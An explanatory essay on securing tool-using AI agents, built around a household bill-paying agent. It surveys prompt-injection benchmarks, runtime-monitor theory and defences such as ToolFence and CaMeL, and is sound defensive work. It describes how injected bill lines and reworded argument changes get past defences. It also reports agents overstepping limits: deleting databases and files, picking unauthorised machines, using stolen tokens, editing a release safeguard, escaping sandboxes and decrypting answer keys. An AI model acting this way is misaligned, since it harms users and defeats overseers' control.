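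Cross reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust to direct injections and 97.13% robust to indirect ones, so indirect attacks got through about 2.9% of the time. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads bills. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap between direct and indirect attacks in the previous generation. OpenAI writes in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the common tests, so it trained a model to attack its other models.

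*FrontierBreach*, from the security firm PromptArmor, applies a single test across several companies. It takes long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adds attacks modelled on ones the firm's researchers have found in real products.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
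| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins of error are too wide to rank neighbouring models with confidence. PromptArmor also advertises its test as the one that succeeds most often against leading models, so its rates should be higher than those for a general sample of attacks. Even so, Opus 5 scored 10.0% on PromptArmor's test and 0.2% per attempt on the test Anthropic uses. A family that read only one of these numbers would get a very different idea of its risk depending on which one it read.

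### What 0.1% means over a hundred attempts

Even a success rate of 0.1% per attempt matters, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or 9.5% when p is 0.1% and n is 100. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.7 was 5% to 6%.

Rounding could explain this gap, since a true rate of 0.055% would give about 5.4%. But it can't explain the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which come from an earlier Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

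| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The reported figure is lower in every row, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average is still 0.1% per attempt. But after 100 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in 63% of the weak scenarios, which is 6.3% of the total. An attacker who learns from each failure should raise the figure, so the scenarios probably differ more than the table suggests.

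This is good news for an owner whose setup is among the strong ones, but owners can't tell from the average whether theirs is. If the household agent resembles a weak scenario, its risk per bill could be ten times the published rate or more, and the attack gets repeated attempts because the agent rereads the unpaid bill every week.

Attackers can also target many families instead of repeatedly trying one. If an attacker sends the plumber's message to 10,000 households with similar agents and it works 0.1% of the time, they can expect about ten households to pay. Willison similarly criticizes products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

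## Can a stricter wrapper tell a proper call from an injected one?

A plain wrapper can't tell a proper call from an injected one. The $210 payment to the false plumber has the same form as a $210 payment to the real one. The two calls differ only in where the account number came from, and neither call contains that information.

The wrapper lacks three kinds of information that would help it detect an injected call. It doesn't have the user's request, so it can't check whether the family asked for a payment. It doesn't have the source of each value, so it can't check whether the account number came from the family or from a stranger's message. It keeps no record of earlier calls, so it can't factor in what the agent has just read.

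*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* requires two records for the decision. One shows who gave authority to whom, and the other shows where each piece of content came from. The bank's system appears in both, because the agent needs authority to use it and reads text from it that outsiders wrote. A wrapper with only the first record can confirm that the family lets the agent make payments, but that check passes for both $210 calls.

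The runtime already handles the user's request and every tool result, so a stricter wrapper could have all this information, but the conclusions it could draw would still be limited.

### What a monitor can learn from one run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about later steps or what the program would have done with different input. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way, and so does a wrapper that records earlier calls.

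Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. First, whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. If Π is the set of a program's possible runs, the rule P must have the form "P(Π) holds if p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π", where p is a test of a single run. Second, once a run breaks the rule, no later step can repair the breach, because the monitor can't wait for one. Third, every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties.

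The $500 limit is a safety property. Some rules about sequences are too, since a monitor can record what has happened. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor needs to record only whether a read has occurred. The household wrapper could block "report" once the agent has called "transactions". This would keep the agent from emailing the bank history it had just read, but the family would also lose its weekly spending summary.

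Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose the family asks the agent to pay the most urgent of three bills. One bill includes a message from the biller claiming that it is urgent, and the agent pays that one. Whether the message influenced the choice depends on which bill the agent would have paid without it, which only a different run could show. The agent might have made exactly the same calls because of the bill's due date.

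A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that it can check in one run and that excludes the unwanted flow. For example, the wrapper could refuse all payments after the agent has read a biller's message. Schneider notes that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, or in the extreme case all runs. The rule in the household example would come close to forbidding everything, because the agent has to read the bills before it can pay them.

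Later researchers gave monitors more power. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes monitors that suppress or insert steps instead of ending the run, and monitors with advance information about the paths a program can take. A wrapper that refuses one call and lets the agent continue is the first kind. The second kind is harder to build for an agent because a language model chooses each step as it goes.

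*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies Schneider's result to agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. If the assistant offers one free slot when a busy period is an ordinary meeting and a different one when that period is a confidential interview, its offers leak something about the reason, even though every slot offered is free. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges each run separately and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any such leak. Each run is acceptable by itself, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm.

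They also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost every step when judging actions one at a time, but flagged the problem when they could compare the two runs. None of the six guard systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed makes that comparison.

The result still allows some checks on payments, because copying is easier to detect than influence. In taint tracking, a wrapper labels each value with its source and follows the label until the value reaches a tool call. Pandey and colleagues agree that a monitor of single runs can catch labelled data this way, with some false alarms. A wrapper could therefore check whether an account number came from a stranger's message, but not whether the message affected the agent's choice between two legitimate bills.

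### Four levels of checking

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much each stricter kind of check adds. They built a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools, including email, file editing, a shell and the settings of industrial equipment. They then put four monitors between the agent and the tools:

- A tool allowlist permits or refuses whole tools. For the household, it would permit "pay" for any payee.
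- Simple argument checks also examine the values in a call, such as the recipient of an email.
- Hardened argument checks do the same but resist disguised values, such as an extra recipient in a list or a web address that resembles an approved one.
- Task-bound permissions cover only what the user's request calls for. The strictest monitor combines them with a rule on where confidential data may go.

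Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants of attacks that work when nothing blocks them, and counted how many each monitor would let through. They also ran the tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 156 attack runs for each combination of model and defence.

| Monitor | Attack variants admitted, of 33 | Attack success rate, 1.5B model | Attack success rate, 7B model |
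|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allowlist | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions and data-flow rule | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs under the strictest monitor, which refused nearly all of those calls.

Simple and hardened checks performed about equally with the real models because the attacks on those models did not disguise their arguments. In a simulation where the attacker did disguise them, varying the arguments over up to 25 attempts, the attack success rate was 84.6% against simple checks and 30.8% against hardened ones.

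An allowlist can be more useful if the owner fits it to each task. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) switches tools off in a test environment, observes which tasks an agent can still complete, and uses the results to give each type of task its own list. This cut the number of authorised tools by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks. An attacker starting from one compromised tool could reach at most 15.9% of the high-risk tools, compared with all of them under full access. But like AgentDojo's tool filter, the method limits which tools an agent can call, not which arguments it passes to them.

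With the strictest monitor, the attack success rates of 1.3% and 7.7% correspond to 2 and 12 successes in 156 runs each. All 14 successes came from one task, in which the agent may write a status report and the attacker wants the report to contain a false statement. If the runs were split evenly across the 13 tasks, each task had 12 runs, so the attack succeeded in every run of that task with the larger model. The monitor thus left a small, fixed set of attacks possible, and the model's behavior determined how often they worked.

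In this test, the strictest monitor did not lower either model's completion rate when there were no attacks. The larger model completed 99% of tasks with or without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the monitor also blocked unauthorised calls that the model made by mistake.

These results come from two small open models and a fixed set of attacks, so they don't show what a current frontier model or an adaptive attacker would do. Aljumaily and colleagues also point out that their strictest monitor permits exactly what their test counts as authorised, which makes part of its success automatic. A real owner has to write the permissions and will miss some. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeys the attacker, average harm on a ten-point scale was 0.69 with a complete set of rules and 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being missing.

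A detector did even better with the larger model. No attack succeeded in 156 runs when the researchers marked the outside text as untrusted and had the same model screen it for injections. That result, too, holds only for fixed attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers got past 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. A monitor with task-bound permissions doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help get an unauthorised payee past it.

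### How a $100 payment gets its permission

Writing separate permissions for every request would be too much work for a person. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to write them and ordinary code to enforce them. In its main example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill file.

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model turns the request into a list of permissions. It receives only the user's request and trusted definitions of the tools, so an injection in a bill can't influence it.
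2. Each permission states where the sensitive arguments must come from. Here the amount has to match the $100 in the request, and the payee has to come from the bill file that the user named. The permission covers one payment.
3. The agent reads the bill, finds that the payee is a company called BillPay, and proposes a payment of $100 to it.
4. The monitor checks the tool, the arguments and the number of uses left. Everything matches, so it reserves the single use and sends the call to the bank. When the bank confirms the payment, the permission is used up.
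5. If injected text from another source leads the agent to propose $100 to the attacker's account, the monitor refuses the call because the payee doesn't match.

The monitor keeps the attacker's text as evidence of what the agent has read. Evidence can supply a value that a permission requires, but it can't create a permission. Li and colleagues describe these rules as a Petri net, a type of diagram in which tokens move between places. Only the user's request or an approved extension can create the token that a payment uses up.

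The first list of permissions may omit something the task needs. For example, an agent that has to send a file in reply to an email may find that it must first search a cloud drive. ToolFence then asks another isolated model whether the request justifies the extra permission. This model receives the tool and the required source of each argument, but not the argument values, such as account numbers. If it approves, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks it as usual.

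Li and colleagues used AgentDojo to count the attacks that need this level of checking, comparing the tool calls each task requires with those the attacker requires. Of the 629 attack cases, 524 are cross-tool attacks, which need at least one tool that the task doesn't. Another 85 are same-tool attacks, and the remaining 20 are ambiguous, mostly attempts to stop the agent from working. The last two groups make up 17% of the cases, the same share that Debenedetti and colleagues had found to need only the task's own tools. Same-tool attacks are most common in the simulated bank, at 42 of 144 cases, so they matter more for an agent that pays bills than their share of all cases would imply.

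No AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models Li and colleagues tested. Without a defence, 21.2% of attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, a mix of injected tool results and poisoned memories succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B in 5.1% of attacks with ToolFence, compared with 45.4% without a defence. When Li and colleagues removed the rules that tie a call's arguments to their sources, the rate rose to 24.0%, and the agent completed almost no additional tasks.

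Removing the option to extend permissions left attack success about the same, at 4.8%, but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed without any defence. A fixed list of permissions written from the request alone therefore blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

The extensions may also explain some of the failures on long attacks. A third benchmark, AgentLAB, spreads an attack over several emails, calendar entries and files, so that each legitimate step leads the agent closer to the harmful one. ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%, the lowest rate among the defences tested but still high. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful action look necessary to the work, and the reviewing model may then approve too broad a permission. The attacks were optimised against another model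 and then left unchanged, so an attacker targeting ToolFence directly might do better.

### When the false payee comes from the right source

ToolFence might not protect the household from the forged $210 bill. If the family asks the agent to pay its bills, a permission could require the payee's account to come from the "bills" command. The attacker's account meets this requirement because the command returns the forged bill too.

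A similar problem appeared in a separate test of ToolFence's permissions. With all the checks on, including the limit on uses, the monitor accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Li and colleagues regard this as a built-in limit of checking where values come from, since the monitor can't tell a payee the user chose from one an attacker persuaded the user to name.

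The household can do better with a source that outsiders can't edit. ToolFence can also require a value to match a trusted record fixed before the task begins, and the family could keep such a record of its billers and their account numbers. The forged bill would then fail the check, but so would a genuine bill after the plumber changed banks, until someone in the family confirmed the new account and updated the record.

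Defences inside the model also have trouble with changed arguments. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes it treat text as an instruction, then subtracts that pattern while the model reads tool results. Across five open models, this cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%.

Russinovich then searched for wordings that would still get through on one of those models, gpt-oss-20b. The search succeeded in 3 of 18 test cases when the attack needed a different tool, and in 13 of 18 when it kept the legitimate tool and changed an argument. Mild wording that presented the new value as a correction worked best.

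The two kinds of attack seem to work differently inside the model. For changed arguments, simple classifiers applied to the model's activity on the injected passage did no better than chance at predicting whether it would comply, but they predicted this well once the model was writing the argument. The model had typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted the value, roughly 1,300 characters into its output. CounterSteer doesn't alter text the model has written itself, including that quotation. Steering the model during writing as well reduced the number of successful attacks only from 13 to 11.

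Training the model can help more. With SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's instructions over injected ones, the same search succeeded in only 1 of 18 cases, although the training had included the same families of wording. But in AgentDojo's simulated bank, an attacker that rewrote its injections after each failure succeeded about 46% of the time against SecAlign and CounterSteer. The successful injection was a false line on a bill. Russinovich describes it as "data, not an instruction", so a defence against instructions has little to act on. He recommends adding controls on where a call's arguments come from.

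For the household, provenance controls would have to include the record of trusted accounts. A rule that accepts any payee from "bills" would admit the false line for the same reason it admits the forged bill.

### CaMeL and the cost of strict checks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, changes how the agent plans. Li and colleagues explain that it divides planning and reading between two models and a restricted interpreter, a program that runs only a limited set of instructions.

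The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For the household, the program might fetch the bills, take the payee and amount from each, and call "pay". The interpreter runs these steps. When a step needs information from an email or message, a second model extracts it, but this model can't call tools or change the program. The interpreter also tags every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call.

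An injected message can't add a step to the program. If the family asks for its bills to be paid, text on a bill can't cause a call to "report", because the program was complete before any model read the bill. The attacker can still supply a false value for an existing step by putting a false line on a bill. Russinovich notes that designs of this kind don't aim to stop that attack. If the owner writes a policy on permitted payees, it could catch the false value.

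Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Li and colleagues measured only 43.1% for CaMeL with Qwen3-max, which completed 66.3% without a defence. The lower undefended score explains only part of the gap between CaMeL's two results, because CaMeL's score was 92% of the undefended agent's in the first comparison but 65% in the second. At 92%, CaMeL would have completed about 61% of tasks with Qwen3-max.

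The test setup seems a more likely cause of the drop in completed tasks than a weaker model's difficulty with writing programs. The three other models that Li and colleagues tested completed between 52.3% and 74.5% of tasks without a defence, and with CaMeL each kept between 61% and 65% of its own score. The strongest model kept about the same share as Qwen3-max. Li and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their own test system, used the same model for both of its roles, gave all defences the same limits on output length and retries, and counted execution errors as failed tasks. CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool calls, so the shared limits could have hurt it more. Li and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, so 43.1% is better evidence of how hard CaMeL is to transfer than of the best it can do.

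The table gives their results for several defences with Qwen3-max.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate, AgentDojo | Attack success rate, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| Tool filter | 48.3% | 1.5% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| AttriGuard | 61.2% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

The tool filter selects tools at the start of the task, like the filter that cut successful attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5% in the original AgentDojo tests. Here it lowered the task completion rate by 18 percentage points, probably because the model often left out a tool it later needed.

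AttriGuard avoids part of the limit that Schneider identified. For each proposed call, it replays the agent with the influence of outside text reduced and tests whether the agent would still make the call. This lets it look for influence as well as copying. The replays take time, and Li and colleagues warn that AttriGuard may reject legitimate actions in long tasks where the user has told the agent to follow an outside document. For example, a website may tell the agent to fetch a login code from the user's mailbox, and the agent has to act on that text to complete the task.

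Running times differed more than completion rates. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, an undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average, ToolFence 10.3 seconds and CaMeL 81.7 seconds. CaMeL has to write a program, run it, correct its errors and call the second model for outside text. ToolFence needs no extra model call when an existing permission covers the proposed call. On Agent Security Bench, a version of ToolFence that had a model judge every call took twice as long as the full system and let through 7.0% of attacks instead of 5.1%.

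A family that pays a dozen bills a month could accept a minute's wait, but not an agent that fails to pay a third of them. For such a narrow job, the owner could avoid much of the difficulty by writing the few permissions by hand. ToolFence and CaMeL have to derive permissions from requests because their users may ask for almost anything.

### False content in a permitted call

A monitor can enforce every permission correctly and still let an attacker choose what the agent writes. In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the remaining attacks made the agent put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. Their simulation also includes an email to a permitted recipient that links to a phishing page. The tool, recipient and purpose match the user's request, and only the content is wrong.

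The researchers also simulated the worst case, a model that obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack in their collection. Behind the strictest monitor, the attacker still achieved something in 23.1% of runs, equivalent to 3 of the 13 tasks. None of these runs included an action they rated as severe. But they rated severity by tool, so a false report scored 3 out of 10 whatever it contained. An operator who relies on that report to decide whether a pressure reading is safe could reasonably rate it much higher.

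The household's "report" command has this weakness. The family asks for a summary of the month's bills, and the agent emails it to one of the parents, who is a saved contact. A message on the plumber's bill has led the agent to add that the family missed a payment and should pay it through a link. The wrapper can confirm that the parent may receive email, but it can't check the claim about the missed payment unless it has a record of what the family owed and a rule that compares every sentence of the email with that record.

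Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checks can't reduce this remaining risk, and they send such calls to a simulated human reviewer. The owner can sometimes remove the argument instead. The household wrapper could write the summary itself, taking the amounts directly from the bank and including no links, just as the safest version of the hotel tool took the hotel from the session. The agent would then have nowhere to write the false sentence, but the family could no longer ask it to use the email to explain an unusual month.

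## What can an agent do wrong when nobody is attacking it?

Even if every bill is genuine and no message contains an injection, the household agent can spend money the family wanted to keep, because paying bills takes judgement. The agent has to work out which payee the family means, how much to send, whether the family has agreed to the payment and whether the debt exists. The wrapper checks the command, the amount and the email contact, but these checks can't show whether the agent has judged any of those things correctly.

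### Four errors that pass the wrapper's checks

The agent may choose the wrong target. Suppose the family has used two plumbers called Miller, one of whom has retired. The family asks the agent to send Miller $210 for last week's repair, and the agent picks the retired one. A stricter wrapper that pays only billers on the family's record would accept this call too, because both Millers are on that record.

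An agent can also take the right kind of action on the wrong scale. The family's insurer accepts either $40 a month or $480 a year, and the family has always paid monthly. An agent that pays the full $480 stays under the $500 limit, but it may leave too little in the account for the rent.

A vague instruction can lead the agent to infer a permission that the family never gave. "Deal with the plumber's bill" might mean paying it or asking him about an hour he didn't work. If the agent pays, the family loses its best chance to dispute the charge. Systems such as ToolFence, which use a language model to turn the request into permissions, offer little protection here. That model interprets the same vague sentence and may well infer the same permission.

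The agent may also act on a false belief. The electricity company sends a reminder for $130, with a new reference number, while the family's payment is still on its way. The "bills" command returns the reminder as an unpaid bill, and the agent pays the same debt twice. A technical fault can also cause a double payment. If the bank makes a payment but the confirmation never arrives, an agent that concludes the payment failed will probably try again.

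The wrapper's author can write rules for the errors they foresee, such as refusing a second payment of the same amount to the same payee within a month. That rule would stop the duplicate electricity payment but wouldn't help with the two Millers. It would also stop the family from paying separately for two children's swimming lessons.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the job needs

Agents also often make poor choices between tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. They wrote 544 simulated tasks in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and business. Each task came with six tools, any of which could do the whole job. Three had ordinary permissions, and the other three had more power than the task needed, such as administrator access or a way around an approval step. Two language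 models and then human reviewers checked that each weaker tool was sufficient.

The first call to each weaker tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeded. The stronger tools worked on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever, within the five-turn limit, an agent used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

In one task, a user asked an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called the ordinary enrolment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called an administrator's tool that forced the entry through and bypassed the university's enrolment rules.

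The table gives failure rates for eleven models. The overall rates are averages of the paper's figures for five types of risk, weighted by the number of tasks of each type. The other columns show three of those types.

| Model | All tasks | Higher authority than needed | Bypassing a safeguard | Affecting more people or systems than asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
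| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
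| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |

For some models, tool errors explain most of the failures. GPT-5.2 failed 53 times. It chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 of those cases, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors reduce a model's confidence in the weaker tools. Their definition of failure is strict, because it counts agents that try two weaker tools before escalating, but a simple retry would have worked every time.

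Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was existing safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's use of needlessly strong tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another model, use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests seems to be a different skill from choosing a tool no stronger than a harmless task needs.

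Instructing models to prefer weaker tools and to retry before escalating helped, but the effect faded as errors accumulated. Training worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward finishing with a weaker tool and penalise escalating too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. The training tasks differed from the test tasks but followed the same design, so the improvement could be smaller in real work.

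A simpler remedy is for the wrapper's owner not to offer the stronger tool. Goel found that an agent that needed only to read and write files often overstepped by using a shell. It never did so after an allowlist removed the shell. With the allowlist, the agent completed six tasks instead of seven, a difference too small to mean much.

When a wrapper's author adds a safer command, they should remove the old one it replaces. Suppose the author of the household wrapper adds a command that pays only recorded billers, but keeps the old "pay" command for emergencies. The first time the safer command times out, the agent may treat that as an emergency and use the old one.

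### Deletions that nobody asked for

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Railway, the company's hosting provider, published an account by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated deleting a storage volume as a reasonable step. It found a Railway access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion request. The token was valid, so Railway carried out the request immediately.

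In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS says the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to the founder's statement in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but concedes that its interface didn't make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data from its disaster backups.

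A narrower wrapper that held the token itself and offered only two commands, one to add a domain and one to remove it, would have prevented this deletion, as long as the agent couldn't read a copy of the token elsewhere. Railway's API now also gives users 48 hours to undo a deletion, as its website already did, which helps even when an agent has too much access.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a second case, from inside the company, in which a user authorised the deletion of three named remote virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that generation, couldn't find those names where it looked. It chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

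Here the agent needed a delete command because its task was to delete machines. A wrapper with a general "delete machine" command would have let it delete all three machines it substituted for the ones the user named. A task-bound permission listing the three names in the user's request would have blocked those deletions, but it would not have protected a user who named the wrong machine by mistake.

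In July 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an investor, Matt Shumer, who lost nearly all the files on his Mac. In another report, the agent cleared database tables by running tests that destroy data. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained the usual cause of the file deletions. The agent tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that records where the user's home folder is, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users gave the agent full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such cases extremely rare but said they should not happen even with full access.

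A wrapper could have prevented this error by creating and clearing the temporary folder itself, at a path the agent can't choose. That would be enough for an agent with a few fixed commands. A coding agent with a shell has many other ways to delete files, so its owner would do better to rely on a sandbox that blocks writes outside the project folder.

The three cases differ in how much the agent's job required the dangerous operation. Managing web domains never requires deleting a database, so the owner can remove that operation without losing anything. Cleaning up old machines does require deletion, which a wrapper can only restrict. A fixed set of tools rules out only the operations it omits, so Abdelwahab claims too much in writing that the predefined tools in Railway's own server for agents make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Using the remaining operations safely still takes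 judgement, which a wrapper can't supply. The household agent exists to pay bills, so its owner can't remove the payment command, even though it is the most dangerous one.

### Stronger models make different mistakes

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that weaker models more often misjudge the situation and make obvious mistakes. Stronger models make fewer errors, but they more readily find unexpected routes to a goal, often ones that nobody had thought to block. Anthropic had seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. A model also worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

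In the household, a weak model might misread a $900 roofing bill as $90. A stronger model might read it correctly, learn that "pay" refuses anything above $500, and send two payments of $450. Both payments comply with the wrapper's limit, which applies to each call, but the family may have set that limit so that a person would look at every large bill. A limit per bill would close this gap, but the wrapper's author has to anticipate the problem.

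OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 fits Anthropic's description. The company replayed its staff's past coding tasks with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using a model to simulate the tools. The newer model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, although such actions remained rare. OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding work partly to models pushing to finish the task and partly to their treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that GPT-5.6's greater persistence explains some of the increase, and it found that telling the model to keep going could make the problem worse. Telling a family's agent not to stop until every bill is paid could therefore make it more likely to take actions the family would object to.

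Model size still helps an agent avoid ordinary mistakes. In a test of finishing a task without overwriting the user's changes, Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and the smallest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.73. But the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. OpenAI had stopped relying on extra cautionary instructions with GPT-5.6, which might explain some of the drop.

### Will better models supply the judgement?

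If poor judgement is a flaw in current models, owners could reasonably expect newer models to show less of it, even with the same wrappers. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months after the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, browsing, sales and project management software. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions made the tasks hard, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user.

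| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Other tests in the same card show similar progress. When the software blocked an action, for instance with an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after finishing Astra's training, so Astra can't have been trained on it. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Sol had 73 serious overreaches and Astra had 34.

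Sol may have been an easy model to beat. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that Sol was much worse in this area than Anthropic's models. Sol also made more unauthorised transactions than Terra, a smaller model of the same generation, whose rate was 24.6% without the policy. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily have better judgement. Judgement seems to depend heavily on what the developer trains for, and a developer can get that wrong in the next model too.

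The policy cut Sol's error rate on transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, close to the 6.8% that Astra, the new model, had without it. This suggests that many of Sol's errors came from not having been told when to ask, which an owner can fix today. But even with the policy, Astra had an error rate of 4.3% on these deliberately difficult tasks, and transactions are the household agent's main job.

Astra still sometimes took actions that nobody had authorized. In one replayed task, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without being told it could. In another, it edited the release script to make an exception to a safeguard that allowed releases only from the reviewed version of the code. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, even though its serious overreaches were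 rarer overall. Those occurred in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, so a company that ran several thousand such tasks a day could expect more than one a day.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that stating a limit clearly made Astra much less likely to cross it. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and OpenAI says it is unclear how far this affected its behavior. The result may not carry over to bookkeeping, but it suggests that owners of capable models should spell out even the limits that seem obvious.

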